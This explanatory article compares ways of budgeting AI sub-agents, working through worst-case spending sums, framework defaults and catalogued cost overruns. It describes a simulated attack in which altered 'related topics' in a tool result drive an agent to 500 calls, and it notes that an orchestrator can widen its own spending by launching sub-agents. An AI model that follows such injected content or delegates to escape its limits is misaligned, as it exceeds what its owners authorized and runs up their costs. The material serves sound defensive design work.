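# Budgets for AI sub-agents: new grants, divided allocations and shared pools

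## What a sub-agent is and what its budget limits

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it chooses an action, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses again. An agent that splits a task, launches other agents on the parts and combines their results is an orchestrator, and the agents it launches are its sub-agents. Running agents costs money, and some agents can spend money themselves, so their owners can set a budget, a limit on some quantity that the work uses up. Somebody has to decide whether each sub-agent's budget is a new sum, a share of the orchestrator's budget, or a common balance that all the agents draw on. The choice affects how much a single request can cost and who in effect approved that cost.

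Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a small example of the loop. A programmer asks Claude to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests the test command, and the surrounding software runs it and returns three failures. The model reads the two relevant files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, which all pass. It then writes a short reply, which ends the loop because it contains no tool call. Each pass through the loop is a turn, and this job took four. A harder job can chain dozens of tool calls, and if nobody sets a limit, the loop runs until the model finishes.

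### How one agent launches another

An orchestrator launches a sub-agent with a tool call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the launch tool is called "Agent". According to Anthropic's documentation, the orchestrator writes an instruction and passes it to the tool. That instruction is normally the only thing the orchestrator itself hands over, so it has to include any file path, error message or earlier decision the sub-agent needs. The sub-agent then runs its own loop in its own conversation, while the orchestrator waits or carries on. By default, the tool immediately returns a notice that the sub-agent has started, and the sub-agent's final message arrives in a later turn. The orchestrator receives only that message, and everything the sub-agent read and tried along the way stays in the sub-agent's conversation.

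In Docker's agent software, a developer lists the sub-agents that an agent may use, and listing them switches on a tool for handing them tasks, according to Docker's *Agent Configuration*. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, launches sub-agents, sends them follow-up instructions, waits for their results and closes them. A user might ask Codex to review a code change with separate sub-agents for security, bugs and maintainability. Codex also has an experimental batch tool that launches one worker for each row of a table.

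Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the same procedure in a larger job. When a user asks a research question, the lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan, because the system cuts off the agent's working text once it passes 200,000 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one). It then launches sub-agents on different parts of the question, and each of them searches the web and returns findings. The lead agent combines the findings and, if it decides it needs more, can launch further sub-agents or change its strategy. Nobody fixes the number of agents at the start, so budgeting for them is awkward.

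Anthropic found that each sub-agent's written instructions need an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Early versions let the lead agent write instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early agents also launched 50 sub-agents for simple queries. Anthropic then added rules of thumb to the prompts: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, 2 to 4 sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than 10 sub-agents for complex research. These numbers resemble budgets, but a model can exceed them because they are only advice.

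Systems also differ in who decides to launch sub-agents. OpenAI's Codex launches them only when the user explicitly asks. In Claude Code, the model can decide when to launch sub-agents and how many. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models did. Claude Code's standard configuration therefore instructs that model not to launch sub-agents unless someone asks. Anthropic also advises developers to set limits, which the software enforces even if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

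A sub-agent may be able to launch its own sub-agents. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that launches a separate verifier for each problem it finds. The launching agent is the parent and the new one is its child. The first agent and all its descendants form an agent tree. The number of sub-agents that one agent launches is its fan-out. Claude Code by default allows three layers below the main conversation and 20 sub-agents running at once, with no limit on the total launched in a session. Codex by default allows one layer and six open agent threads. These settings restrict the shape of the tree but not how much each agent in it may use.

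### New context and new allowance

People often describe a sub-agent as starting "fresh", and the word can mean two different things.

A sub-agent gets a new context window, which is all the text a model can refer to when it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic compares it to working memory. According to Anthropic, most recent Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and its other models have 200,000. As an agent works, the window fills with instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages and tool results. One large file can take up thousands of tokens. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which may leave out specific instructions from early on.

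A sub-agent with its own context window can read dozens of files while its parent's window grows by only a short report. Separate windows also help because, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, models become less reliable when logs and exploratory notes bury the useful information.

"Fresh" can also mean a new allowance, which authorizes a sub-agent to consume resources. A system can give each sub-agent its own context window without a new allowance, as Claude Code does. Anthropic states that sub-agents' requests to the model count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation. If a developer has set a dollar cap on the run, the sub-agents' spending counts toward that too.

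An agent can also have an old context and a new allowance. A developer can resume a Claude Code session through Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, which restores the full earlier conversation. Anthropic says the dollar cap on the new call covers only what that call spends, not earlier spending in the session. Another kind of sub-agent, the fork, starts with a copy of its parent's whole conversation, but its spending still counts toward the shared bill.

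A good reason to give a sub-agent a clean context is not by itself a reason to give it a larger budget. A new context window or a summary helps an agent that has run out of context, but not one that has run out of budget. Docker's *Budget* therefore counts the two separately, so summarising a conversation resets the context length but not the count of budget used.

### What a budget can count

Tokens are the most direct measure of what a model does, though systems count them differently. An agent's software usually resends the whole conversation to the model with each request. Anthropic's *Task budgets* counts each piece of text once, so a tool result of 2,800 tokens uses 2,800 tokens however often the software resends it. A limit on total input and output, such as Docker's, may count the same text again at every request. Two token budgets of equal size can therefore allow different amounts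 of work.

Money is easier for an owner to reason about, but a dollar limit covers only what the system can price. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a limit for agents that run on Anthropic's servers. It counts model tokens at their public list price, web searches at $10 per thousand, and running time at $0.08 an hour. It would not count a $300 printer that an agent ordered from a shop, so a firm that wants to limit purchases needs a check at the point of payment. Under Docker's dollar limit, a model with no known price adds nothing to the total, and the software can only warn that some spending is not counted.

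Budgets can also count activity. A limit on turns stops the loop after a set number of passes. In the test-fixing example above, a limit of two turns would have ended the job before the edit. A limit on tool calls counts individual actions, which matters when each call costs money or has consequences. A budget can also limit working time. Docker counts the time agents spend on their turns but not the time a session sits idle, so the budget does not run out while the user is away.

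One job can have several of these limits at once. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, write such a budget as a vector, a list with one number for each quantity. They rule out exchanging one quantity for another unless someone authorises it separately, so an agent with money left over doesn't get an extra tool call.

Where the limit attaches matters just as much. Some limits attach to a single agent. Claude Code lets a developer set a maximum number of turns for one sub-agent, and the Codex batch tool gives each worker 1,800 seconds by default. Other limits attach to a whole run. *Budgets*, from the coding-agent company Ellipsis, describes default limits of $50 for an agent run and $2 for a code review, as well as caps on the account's total spending over rolling periods. A limit can also cover a group of people. *Cortex Agents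 shared resource budgets*, from the data-storage company Snowflake, gives the example of a finance department whose members share 500 credits a month for their use of one agent. Some limits attach to a credential. *Agent Iteration Budgets* explains that LiteLLM, software that passes requests from agents to models, stores an agent's limits with its access key but applies them to each session.

It is easy to misjudge which of these levels a budget applies to. On Anthropic's servers, a developer can save a set-up, called a deployment, that starts new sessions. The platform copies the deployment's budget onto each session, so it limits each run separately but doesn't limit their total.

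Some budgets are only advisory. The task budget shows the model a running countdown of its remaining tokens so that it can pace itself and finish cleanly, but Anthropic says the model may occasionally exceed it. The platform enforces a session budget by stopping requests to the model once spending reaches the cap.

### A cost control and a grant of authority

The usual reason to set a budget is to limit spending. Avilla (2026) points out in *Budgets*, a guide to Anthropic's session caps, that rising costs don't by themselves stop an unattended agent. A coding agent can retry an unreliable test all night, and without a cap the owner learns the cost only when the invoice arrives.

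Zhu and Wang see these limits differently, as an "authorization boundary". Their examples are a purchasing agent that may spend at most $500 and an agent that handles an outage and may make at most 20 changes to live systems. Those 20 changes may cost almost nothing, but each could do damage, so the limit sets how many the agent may make under one approval. A spending limit also caps the loss if things go badly, and it allows the agent to spend up to that amount without asking again.

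This kind of permission differs from an agent's scope, which is the set of tools, data and kinds of action open to it. Two sub-agents can both have permission to place orders, and neither has less of it because the other has it too. But if $40 remains and one of them spends it, the other cannot. (Whether a sub-agent also inherits its parent's tools and passwords is a question about scope, and a budget does not settle it.)

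When a parent launches a child, assessing cost requires knowing only how much the whole tree can spend, while assessing authority also requires knowing whether the parent had that spending to give.

### Where a sub-agent's budget can come from

Suppose a firm lets a purchasing agent spend up to $500 and make up to 40 tool calls to buy supplies for a two-day workshop. The $500 covers all costs, including the goods and the model provider's charges. Together, these two limits are the root budget, which a person or organisation grants for the whole task. The agent launches 5 sub-agents, one each for stationery, name badges, snacks, cables and printed handouts. Each of these launches 3 more, one for each supplier it wants to compare. All 20 sub-agents need tool calls to do anything useful, and some will need money. The firm approved the root budget without specifying anything for the sub-agents.

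There are three arrangements it could use.

A new grant is a sub-agent budget that does not reduce any other budget. For example, each worker in a Codex batch job has its own time limit, no matter how many workers there are.

With a divided budget, each sub-agent's allowance comes out of its parent's, and the parent can no longer spend that amount. Zhu and Wang make the transfer a single step, so the allowance leaves the parent's balance at the moment the sub-agent receives it.

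A shared pool is a single balance that every agent in the run draws on, with no fixed shares. In Anthropic's session budgets, for example, all the agents in a session share one dollar cap, and none has a cap of its own.

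## How splitting a task multiplies what the agents may spend

If the workshop firm chooses new grants, the easiest rule is to give every sub-agent a copy of the root budget. Each agent may then spend up to $500 and make up to 40 tool calls. The purchasing agent launches 5 sub-agents and each of them launches 3 more, which makes 1 + 5 + 15 = 21 agents. Together they may spend $10,500 and make 840 tool calls, although the firm approved only $500 and 40 calls.

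No agent in this tree exceeds its limit. The snack buyer's account would show at most $500 spent against a $500 grant, as would the accounts of the other 20 agents, so the excess appears only in their combined total.

### The worst case

Let B be the budget that every agent receives, b the number of sub-agents that each agent launches, and D the number of layers below the first agent. The first layer then has b agents. Each of them launches b more, so the second layer has b², the third has b³, and so on down to b^D in the last. Adding the first agent and multiplying by the budget gives the most that the tree may spend:

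B × (1 + b + b² + … + b^D)

When b is greater than 1, the sum in brackets equals (b^(D+1) − 1) / (b − 1). A fan-out of 5 with two layers gives (125 − 1) / 4 = 31 agents, and a third layer brings the tree to 156 agents. If each agent launches only one other, the tree is a chain and the total is B × (D + 1).

Real trees are rarely this even. The purchasing agent has a fan-out of 5 and its sub-agents have a fan-out of 3, so the count is 1 + 5 + (5 × 3). If the stationery buyer launched six sub-agents and the cable buyer none, no neat formula would apply, but the agents could still spend up to B times the number of agents that ever start.

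Most of the spending authority ends up with the agents in the last layer. In the workshop example, those 15 agents may spend $7,500 of the $10,500, and the purchasing agent launched none of them directly. If every agent above the last layer launches five others, the last layer holds about 80 per cent of the total, however many layers there are.

Smaller grants slow this growth but may not stop it. Suppose the firm gives each of the 5 sub-agents $100 and each of the 15 below them $33.33, so the grants in each layer add up to $500. Because these are new grants rather than shares of the original $500, the purchasing agent keeps its own $500, its sub-agents keep their $100 each, and the tree may spend $1,500 in total.

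If each child receives a fraction r of its parent's amount as a new grant, the total is B × (1 + rb + (rb)² + … + (rb)^D). When rb equals 1, as in that example, every layer adds another B. When rb is below 1, the total stays under B / (1 − rb) at any depth. If each parent has five sub-agents and grants each one a tenth of its own amount, rb is 0.5 and the total stays under $1,000. That limit is still twice the $500 the firm approved, and it depends on the fan-out not rising above 5. With 10 sub-agents per parent, rb is 1 again and every layer adds $500.

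Each of these sums is the most that the agents could spend within their limits. If each of the 21 agents spent $20, the bill would be $420, which is within the original grant. Forecasting the bill would require an estimate of how much work each agent will do.

### Which limits hold down the total

A depth limit alone does not cap the total the agents may spend. If the firm allowed only one layer of sub-agents, the purchasing agent could still launch 5 or 500 of them.

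The limit on tool calls helps a little, because launching a sub-agent is a tool call. If launches count toward the 40, no agent can launch more than 40 others. But each of those gets 40 calls of its own. After two rounds of launches, there could be 1 + 40 + 1,600 = 1,641 agents with permission to spend a total of $820,500, and without a depth limit the tree could keep growing.

A limit on how many agents run at once doesn't cap the total either, because a new sub-agent can replace one that has finished. If at most 5 sub-agents may run at a time and each takes ten minutes, the purchasing agent could go through 48 rounds of 5 in an eight-hour day. Those 240 sub-agents would receive $120,000 in new grants altogether.

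Such a limit does slow the spending, which gives the owner time to notice. If each sub-agent can use at most $10 of model time an hour, five running at once can use at most $50 an hour, and an eight-hour deadline for the whole tree would cap their model costs at $400. This doesn't work for purchases, because an agent can spend its whole $500 in one order.

The table shows the most that a tree may spend under different limits when every agent receives a new budget B.

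| Limit in force | Most the tree may spend |
|---|---|
| Depth D only | No ceiling, because the fan-out is open |
| Depth D, with c agents running at once | No ceiling, because new agents can replace finished ones |
| Depth D, with at most b launches by each agent over its whole life | B × (1 + b + b² + … + b^D) |
| At most n launches in the whole run | B × (1 + n) |
| One spending cap over the whole run | The cap, if it takes effect in time |

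A supporter of new grants can therefore keep them and fix the number of sub-agents instead. The firm would then know its largest possible bill before the run started.

A limit also has to apply to the quantity the owner cares about. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, ran an agent that kept retrying a failed step and compared several ways of capping its cost at $0.0054. Limits on steps or turns restricted the number of calls but not their price. With an Anthropic model, which gave longer answers, spending under these limits was as much as 1,395 per cent of the cap.

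### OpenClaw's default limits

OpenClaw is open-source software for running personal AI agents. According to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, sub-agents can launch others down to depth 5, and each agent can have at most 5 active children and 8 child runs in progress at once.

The size of a full tree depends on the depth assigned to the main agent. OpenClaw puts the main agent at depth 0. Agents at depths 1 to 4 can launch others, but those at depth 5 cannot, so a full tree holds 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 agents. If the main agent were at depth 1, the same settings would allow only 781.

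All 3,906 could exist at the same time. Results travel up the tree one level at a time, and a parent combines its children's results before it finishes, so it remains active while they work. If OpenClaw's users gave each agent a new $500 grant, a full tree could spend $1,953,000. (The software's limits on the tree count agents and not money, so this sum is only an illustration.)

One run can launch more than 3,906 agents over time, because the limit of 5 counts only active children. OpenClaw's sample configuration stops a sub-agent after 900 seconds. Even if every sub-agent ran for that long, the main agent could launch 5 every 15 minutes, or 480 direct children a day.

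An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* described the limit of 8 as a global cap, so a tree of any size could have only 8 sub-agents working at a time. The setting has kept its name and value, but it now applies separately to each agent that launches others, so nested orchestrators no longer share the main agent's slots and the whole tree can exceed 8. Since an agent can have only 5 active children by default, a limit of 8 for each parent adds little further restriction.

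A tree of this size is improbable. All 781 agents above the last layer would have to launch five children each, and the model provider's request limits would probably interfere well before that. Owners can lower the settings to, for example, a depth of 2 with 5 children, which gives a full tree of 31 agents. They can also raise them to a maximum depth of 5 with 20 children, which gives a full tree of 3,368,421. A stop command in the main chat cancels the agents below it, but somebody has to notice the problem and send the command.

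### Who chooses the number of sub-agents

In most of these sums the fan-out is given, but the person who grants the budget usually doesn't choose it. In Claude Code the model decides how many sub-agents to launch, and Anthropic warns that one prompt can grow into a tree of agents. So if a firm gives every sub-agent a new $500, the total it has authorized depends on how many sub-agents the model later launches.

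The number of agents grows quickly with how many each one launches. With Claude Code's default of three layers below the main agent, the tree has 15 agents if each agent above the last layer launches 2 others, and 85 if each launches 4. Doubling the launches per agent therefore makes the tree almost six times as large, which is why Claude Opus 5's readiness to delegate matters. A developer who replaces Claude Code's standard instructions, or supplies none, loses the line that tells Opus 5 to wait for a request before delegating, and has to add it back.

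The enforced limits in Anthropic's example turn nesting off, allow five sub-agents at once and stop the whole run when the estimated cost reaches $5. If the model tries to launch a sixth sub-agent while five are running, it gets a message that it has reached the limit and can try again after one finishes. Only the $5 cap therefore limits the cost of the run.

When each sub-agent gets a new grant, delegating also increases the money available for a job. A purchasing agent with $10 left could launch a sub-agent to finish the job, which would add another $500. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to get around the limit, because handing over unfinished work is an ordinary reason to delegate.

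Text that an agent reads can also increase the number of calls it makes. The security company Forcepoint simulated an attack in which a research agent consulted a source that an attacker had altered, SC Media reports. Each lookup returned a padded list of "related topics", and the agent had instructions to investigate related items. With no limit on calls or on how far it could follow related topics, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. An agent with a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic stop for sudden growth made one call, which cost $0.02.

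The simulation tested one agent's use of a tool and involved no sub-agents. Forcepoint set the price at $0.02 per call and ended the demonstration at 500 calls, so the $10 total follows from those two choices. The lookup was also simulated, and the company had not yet seen such an attack in the real world. The protected agent had three safeguards at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. An agent that stops after one call also may not have done much research.

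Still, the same mechanism would apply to an agent that launches a sub-agent for each related topic. The attacker would then influence how many sub-agents the agent launches. If each sub-agent received a new grant of $500, 500 false topics would add $250,000 to what the agents may spend in total.

SC Media also quotes a cost example from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks. The price of a turn rises from about $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by the hundredth turn, because the agent keeps processing a longer conversation. If the rise is steady, a 100-turn session costs about $25, and 20 such sessions cost $500. Each request is small enough to pass a limit on single requests, so that limit does not cap the total, just as a separate limit on each agent does not.

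### Recorded overruns

Khan's paper contains the largest collection of real cases, with 63 confirmed incidents in which an AI agent cost more than its user expected. Khan searched 21 agent projects on GitHub, a site where developers publish code and users report faults. Each project had at least 1,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) and either offered a budget setting or had a fault report with a cost overrun in its title. Keywords such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway" turned up 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110.

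The 110 entries consist of 63 incidents, 28 cases in which a project's maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken budget control, 14 requests for such a control and 5 borderline cases. Each entry links to the original report and quotes from it. One user's unintended bill of about $2,150 dominates the reported losses. In another case, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because the software kept summarising the same conversation.

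Two people labelled the cases independently. The second, Zahid Hussain, was new to the catalogue and did not see the original labels. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of 113 ratings. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters always agree, was high, at 0.837.

That figure is better evidence for the labels than for the number 63. The raters sorted reports into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainer statements and feature requests. Khan explains that the count of confirmed incidents comes from a separate editorial grouping, and that the line between an unfixed bug and a feature request was the hardest to draw. Drawing that line differently would change the count.

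Khan also sorted all 110 entries by cause and assigned 11 of them, from six projects, to delegation fan-out, but does not report how many of these 11 are confirmed incidents. Retry loops account for 27 entries, and a single agent can run up costs that way without launching anything. The raters agreed much less about causes, with a kappa of 0.44, and Khan calls this sorting exploratory. Khan reports the second rater's results in one passage but states in another that only one person did the sorting.

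The 11 cases are weaker evidence about new grants than you would expect from their label. In the typical fault, as Khan describes it, several sub-agents check a shared balance before any of them has recorded its spending, and all go ahead. So these cases mainly show parallel agents overrunning a shared limit. Another 12 entries are more relevant to the problem of the missing total, because they concern software that lacked reliable control over a run's total spending.

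The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because their users had reported overruns, then searched those projects for words associated with overruns. Nobody knows how many runs finished without trouble, so the rate of overruns can't be calculated. The catalogue also omits commercial products that keep their fault reports private. The yearly counts rise from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects and users also grew over that period, and Khan draws no trend from the counts. The dates need some caution too, because Khan dates the collection of the 109 entries to summer and autumn 2025 but counts 15 cases from 2026.

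To reduce the effect of this selection, Khan also sampled 20 popular agent projects without requiring any sign of budget trouble. One person read 186 of their fault reports and found 63 possible cases in 12 of the projects. (The match with the other 63 is a coincidence.) This makes it less likely that overruns are limited to the projects Khan first picked, but it still doesn't give a rate per run or per user.

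Daniel Vaughan's *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, a guide to cost controls in Codex, summarises a June 2026 complaint about many agents using up one allowance. A user ran simple review tasks with several agents in parallel and found 632 log entries for session loops within one second. Codex had created 248 sessions in two days and used the weekly token allowance 20 to 50 times faster than normal. At that rate, an allowance that would normally just last the week would run out in about three and a half to eight and a half hours.

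Vaughan blames an optional mode in which Codex launches sub-agents without waiting for the user to ask. The account is second-hand and rests on one user's report. The 632 log entries also can't simply be a count of agents, because they outnumber the sessions created over the whole two days. The sub-agents drew on the user's existing weekly quota rather than new grants, so splitting the work used up the quota faster but didn't increase it. If each sub-agent had received a new quota, the same burst of launches would also have increased the total amount they could use.

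In *Codex with agents is consuming a massive amount of credits*, a user on OpenAI's community forum reports that using agents consumed more than 20,000 credits and the entire weekly limit in one day, whereas the user's allowance had lasted a month without them. Nobody has verified the figures. The user also suspected that the agents were consuming credits while idle. If so, part of the bill came from a software fault rather than from the number of agents at work.

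## The case for giving each sub-agent a new budget

Many agent systems give every sub-agent some kind of new allowance, but usually as a default setting that nobody justifies. In OpenClaw, each orchestrator below the main agent has its own limit on how many child agents can work at once, and the developers give no reason for this. Codex also sets a default time limit for each worker in a batch job. Claude Code can limit each sub-agent's turns. Anthropic says the software marks the output of a sub-agent stopped by this limit as partial, so that the parent can tell the work is unfinished. None of these limits on slots, time and turns gives a sub-agent money of its own.

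Nous Research's Hermes agent allows each sub-agent 50 rounds of tool calls by default. It's unclear whether this is a new grant. Nous Research's *Agent Loop Internals* describes a single count of rounds shared by the parent and its sub-agents. If the 50 rounds come from that count, they are only the most that one sub-agent could use. The two descriptions may belong to different versions of the software.

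The strongest case for new grants therefore has to borrow reasons that developers give for related choices.

### What the parent can't know in advance

An orchestrator that divides its budget has to choose each sub-agent's share before the sub-agent starts work. This would be especially hard in the system that *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes, where each sub-agent receives one entry from a larger job, together with relevant excerpts from documents. If the entry turns out to be complex, the sub-agent can write a script that launches sub-agents of its own. So it may not be clear to the parent how much work an entry needs until a sub-agent is already working on it.

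Nous Research ran into a similar problem with time limits. Earlier versions of Hermes stopped every sub-agent after five minutes, and later ones after ten. These limits cut off sub-agents that were working normally, because deep code reviews, large research jobs and slow reasoning models often needed more than ten minutes. Hermes now has no time limit by default. A sub-agent stops when it finishes, hits an error or runs out of rounds, and the software also checks for agents that have stopped making progress. Owners can still set a time limit, for example to control the cost of unattended scheduled jobs.

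This is the closest thing to an explicit argument from a framework's developers, and it only partly supports new grants. The old limits already gave each sub-agent a new grant of time, but those grants were too small.

Someone also has to choose the size of a new grant, but making one too large takes nothing away from the other sub-agents. Suppose the purchasing agent divides its $500 equally among its five buyers, and the handouts turn out to cost $160. The handouts buyer has to stop at $100, even if the name badges cost only $40. If each buyer instead had a new grant of $200, the handouts buyer could finish, and the badge buyer's unused $160 would not have come out of anyone else's budget. Together the five might well spend less than $500, although they would have permission to spend $1,000.

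### Faults, shared accounts and extra capacity

Separate budgets also stop one sub-agent's waste from using up the others' allowances. Retry loops were common in Khan's catalogue, so such waste is a realistic worry. If the snack buyer keeps retrying a broken checkout page, it uses up its own 40 tool calls and stops, while the cable buyer still has all 40 of its own. If all the buyers shared one pool of 40 calls, the snack buyer might use most of them before the cable buyer had compared two suppliers.

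A divided budget gives the same protection, though. A buyer allotted eight calls can't use another buyer's eight. The argument from waste is therefore a reason to avoid a shared pool, but it doesn't favour new grants over a divided budget.

Bookkeeping is another argument for new budgets, because every agent that draws on a shared balance needs a way to report what it uses. LiteLLM can cap the calls or dollars in a session only if each call includes the session's identifier, and it offers a setting that requires callers to send one. A firm can manage this among its own agents, but it has less control over agents run by other companies. If the purchasing agent hires a printing company's agent to lay out the handouts, that agent runs on the printer's computers and uses the printer's account with a model provider. The firm's balance would be accurate only if the printer reported every charge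 promptly and honestly.

With a new grant, the two companies can agree on a fixed sum and the printer can track the spending itself. A divided budget is almost as easy, because the purchasing agent subtracts the sum once, when it launches the job, and doesn't need to track each charge.

New grants have a clearer advantage when an agent launches sub-agents to gain capacity. Nous Research's *Delegation & Parallel Work* recommends sub-agents for independent work that can run in parallel and for reasoning-heavy tasks such as debugging. Anthropic gives the example of a code review with separate checks for style, security and test coverage. If the three checks run at the same time, the review takes only as long as the slowest one.

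Dividing a deadline among sub-agents that run at the same time makes little sense, because one sub-agent's use of the time doesn't leave less for the others. If a review has to finish within 30 minutes, each of its three checks can use the full half-hour rather than ten minutes.

Turn limits can work the same way when they are meant to catch a stuck agent. Fifty turns without a result may be a sign that a single agent is stuck, but not when those turns are spread across 20 agents. Dividing one agent's turn limit among its sub-agents would stop healthy ones early. Money is different because a dollar a sub-agent spends is no longer available to the firm, whichever account it came from.

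### The orchestrator sets its own limit

The main objection to new grants, which follows from the worst-case sums, is that whoever chooses the number of sub-agents also chooses the total budget. In most of these systems, that is the orchestrator, the agent the root budget was meant to limit.

In Hermes, the launch call also lets the orchestrator set how many rounds a sub-agent gets. Nous Research's example sensibly gives only ten rounds to a sub-agent that just has to check whether a file exists. But the setting leaves the choice to an agent that may itself be short of budget.

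A careful orchestrator may never abuse the freedom to give each sub-agent a new budget. Even then, the owner relies on its judgement to keep the total cost down and has no enforced limit.

The objection is more serious for actions that nobody can undo. Suppose each of 20 sub-agents has a 1 per cent chance of placing a wrong order that the firm can't cancel. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such order is about 18 per cent. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) therefore separates the decision to launch a sub-agent from the decision to let it take irreversible actions. Permission for those actions draws on a single ledger for the whole tree of sub-agents, which limits the total probability of harm. On this view, giving each sub-agent a new budget for reading or thinking may be acceptable even where giving it a new budget for purchases is not.

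### Fixing the number of sub-agents

New grants are easiest to defend if the owner fixes the number of sub-agents for the whole run. The orchestrator can then decide when to launch them and what they should do, but it can't create more budgets.

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoTrias, a working system with such a limit. EvoTrias searches for better computer programs by repeatedly writing candidates, testing them and building on the good ones. It runs inside a coding agent such as Claude Code. The user's session acts as the orchestrator and launches sub-agents called task executors, each of which builds one candidate.

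Before the search starts, the orchestrator takes three numbers from the user's request or uses the defaults of 50 tasks in total, four running at once and four starting directions. It shows them to the user and waits for confirmation. It then registers them with a separate controller, which locks them for the rest of the run.

The orchestrator next queries the controller to find out whether to continue. The controller creates task identifiers, up to the number that may run at once and within the total of 50, and returns the number of executors to launch. When the orchestrator launches an executor, a small program called a hook intercepts the call. The hook takes the next identifier from the pool and writes it into the new sub-agent's instructions, so neither the orchestrator nor the executor chooses it.

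The executor gets at most three attempts at its candidate and must stop at the first valid result, even if another attempt could improve the score. When it stops, the hook checks the log of attempts, rather than the executor's own account, to see whether the task succeeded. A failed task still counts toward the 50. The orchestrator then asks the controller for more work, and the cycle repeats until the controller replies that the budget has run out.

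If the orchestrator launches too many executors, the pool runs out of identifiers and the extra executors receive none. The orchestrator can't build up a reserve either, because the controller counts unused identifiers before it creates more. Ai and colleagues explain that the run's bookkeeping can't depend on the orchestrator following instructions, because the orchestrator is an autonomous agent too.

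This answers the objection for tasks, but not for everything the agents may use. An executor's instructions include a procedure for a missing identifier, which suggests that an extra executor still starts and uses some tokens before it stops. EvoTrias also launches sub-agents that don't take task identifiers, to propose starting directions and to suggest new ones when the search stalls. Because the bill could vary even with a fixed number of tasks, a firm that wanted to cap total spending would have to count every launch in the tree and cap the cost of each agent.

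In the experiments, a full run of 50 tasks cost $41.37 on average across seven mathematics problems, or about 83 cents a task. Raising the limit on simultaneous tasks from one to eight changed the cost by less than 5 per cent, because the total number of tasks stayed the same. The agents also ran far fewer tests than they were allowed. Fifty tasks with three attempts each permit 150 tests, but the runs on the mathematics problems averaged about 56.

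Ai and colleagues contrast this with CORAL, a system in which each agent runs its own search. Going from one CORAL agent to four multiplied the bill by 3.9. That increase is weak evidence for fixing the number of tasks, because the test more or less guaranteed it. CORAL has no comparable count of tasks, so the researchers gave it a time limit, and each of the four agents could work for the full time. Four new grants of equal time should cost about four times as much as one.

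A fixed headcount also makes new grants less simple. EvoTrias has to keep a shared record of tasks and lock it during updates so that two launches can't change it at once. This is less work than tracking a shared balance of money, because the number of launches changes only when a new sub-agent starts, whereas the balance changes with every model call. But if the printing company's agent could also launch sub-agents, the two companies would again need a common record.

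### The same ceiling as an equal division

If the owner fixes the number of grants, new grants can't raise total spending above what the owner has approved. If at most n sub-agents may start and each receives a new grant of g dollars, together they may spend at most n × g dollars. Dividing a root budget of n × g dollars equally among n sub-agents would set the same ceiling.

In the workshop example, the firm could allow 20 launches with a new grant of $25 each, or it could approve $500 and have the purchasing agent divide it equally among 20 sub-agents. Either way, each sub-agent gets $25 and together they may spend $500, not counting anything the purchasing agent spends itself.

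New grants and divided budgets can differ in what happens to money that a sub-agent doesn't need. Suppose 20 sub-agents each get a new grant of $25. Nineteen spend $15 each, but the one ordering the handouts needs $60 and stops at $25. The run has then cost $310, and the handouts are unfinished because that sub-agent is $35 short, while the others have $190 unspent. If the budget were divided and unspent money returned to the parent, the purchasing agent could pass on the missing $35 and finish the job for $345. A divided budget that doesn't allow returns fails in the same way as new grants.

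The firm could make every new grant large enough for the most expensive part. But it doesn't know which part that will be, so all 20 sub-agents would need $60 each, and the ceiling would rise to $1,200 for a job that costs $345. An overestimate for one sub-agent still wouldn't hurt another, but the firm would have to accept that much higher ceiling.

The two rules also differ when the orchestrator launches fewer sub-agents than it is allowed to. With 12 sub-agents, new grants of $25 each would allow $300 of spending in total, while dividing $500 among them would give each about $41.67.

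A supporter of new grants who accepts a fixed number of sub-agents also accepts a fixed total budget. They can still prefer separate allowances of a set size, which are simple to run and prevent one sub-agent's waste from reducing what the others can use. Such allowances may work well when the parts of a task are alike, as in EvoTrias, where each executor builds one candidate. They suit the workshop less well because its parts need widely different amounts.

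### New turn allowances inside a fixed total

The owner can also give each sub-agent a new allowance for one quantity and set a single limit over all the allowances. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested designs of this kind on 423 problems. Each problem required the agents to write code and a machine-checkable proof that the code met its specification. A parent agent chose the strategy and launched sub-agents to attempt the proof. The parent's turns and the sub-agents' turns all counted toward one total of 50 model calls.

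In the first design, each sub-agent had up to five turns. It started without the results of earlier sub-agents' searches and spent most of its turns looking up mathematical facts again. On average, it submitted only about one attempted proof. A new turn allowance therefore produced less new work than its size suggested.

A later design launched one sub-agent at a time, with up to ten turns. If it failed, the parent could launch another or resume an earlier one with its conversation intact and a new turn allowance. The parent could grant these allowances repeatedly, but the whole run was still limited to 50 calls. If the parent uses one call for each decision and every sub-agent uses ten turns, four rounds take 44 calls. The sub-agent in a fifth round would get only five turns before the run ends.

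The turn limit is thus useful separately from the total, because it makes a sub-agent stop and report so that the parent can decide whether the approach deserves more calls. In the final version, 48.6 per cent of the sub-agents that the parent resumed for a second round found a proof, compared with 18 per cent of those it newly launched. Discussing an earlier version, Yao cautions that the parent tends to resume sub-agents already close to a proof, so the gap doesn't show that resuming is better.

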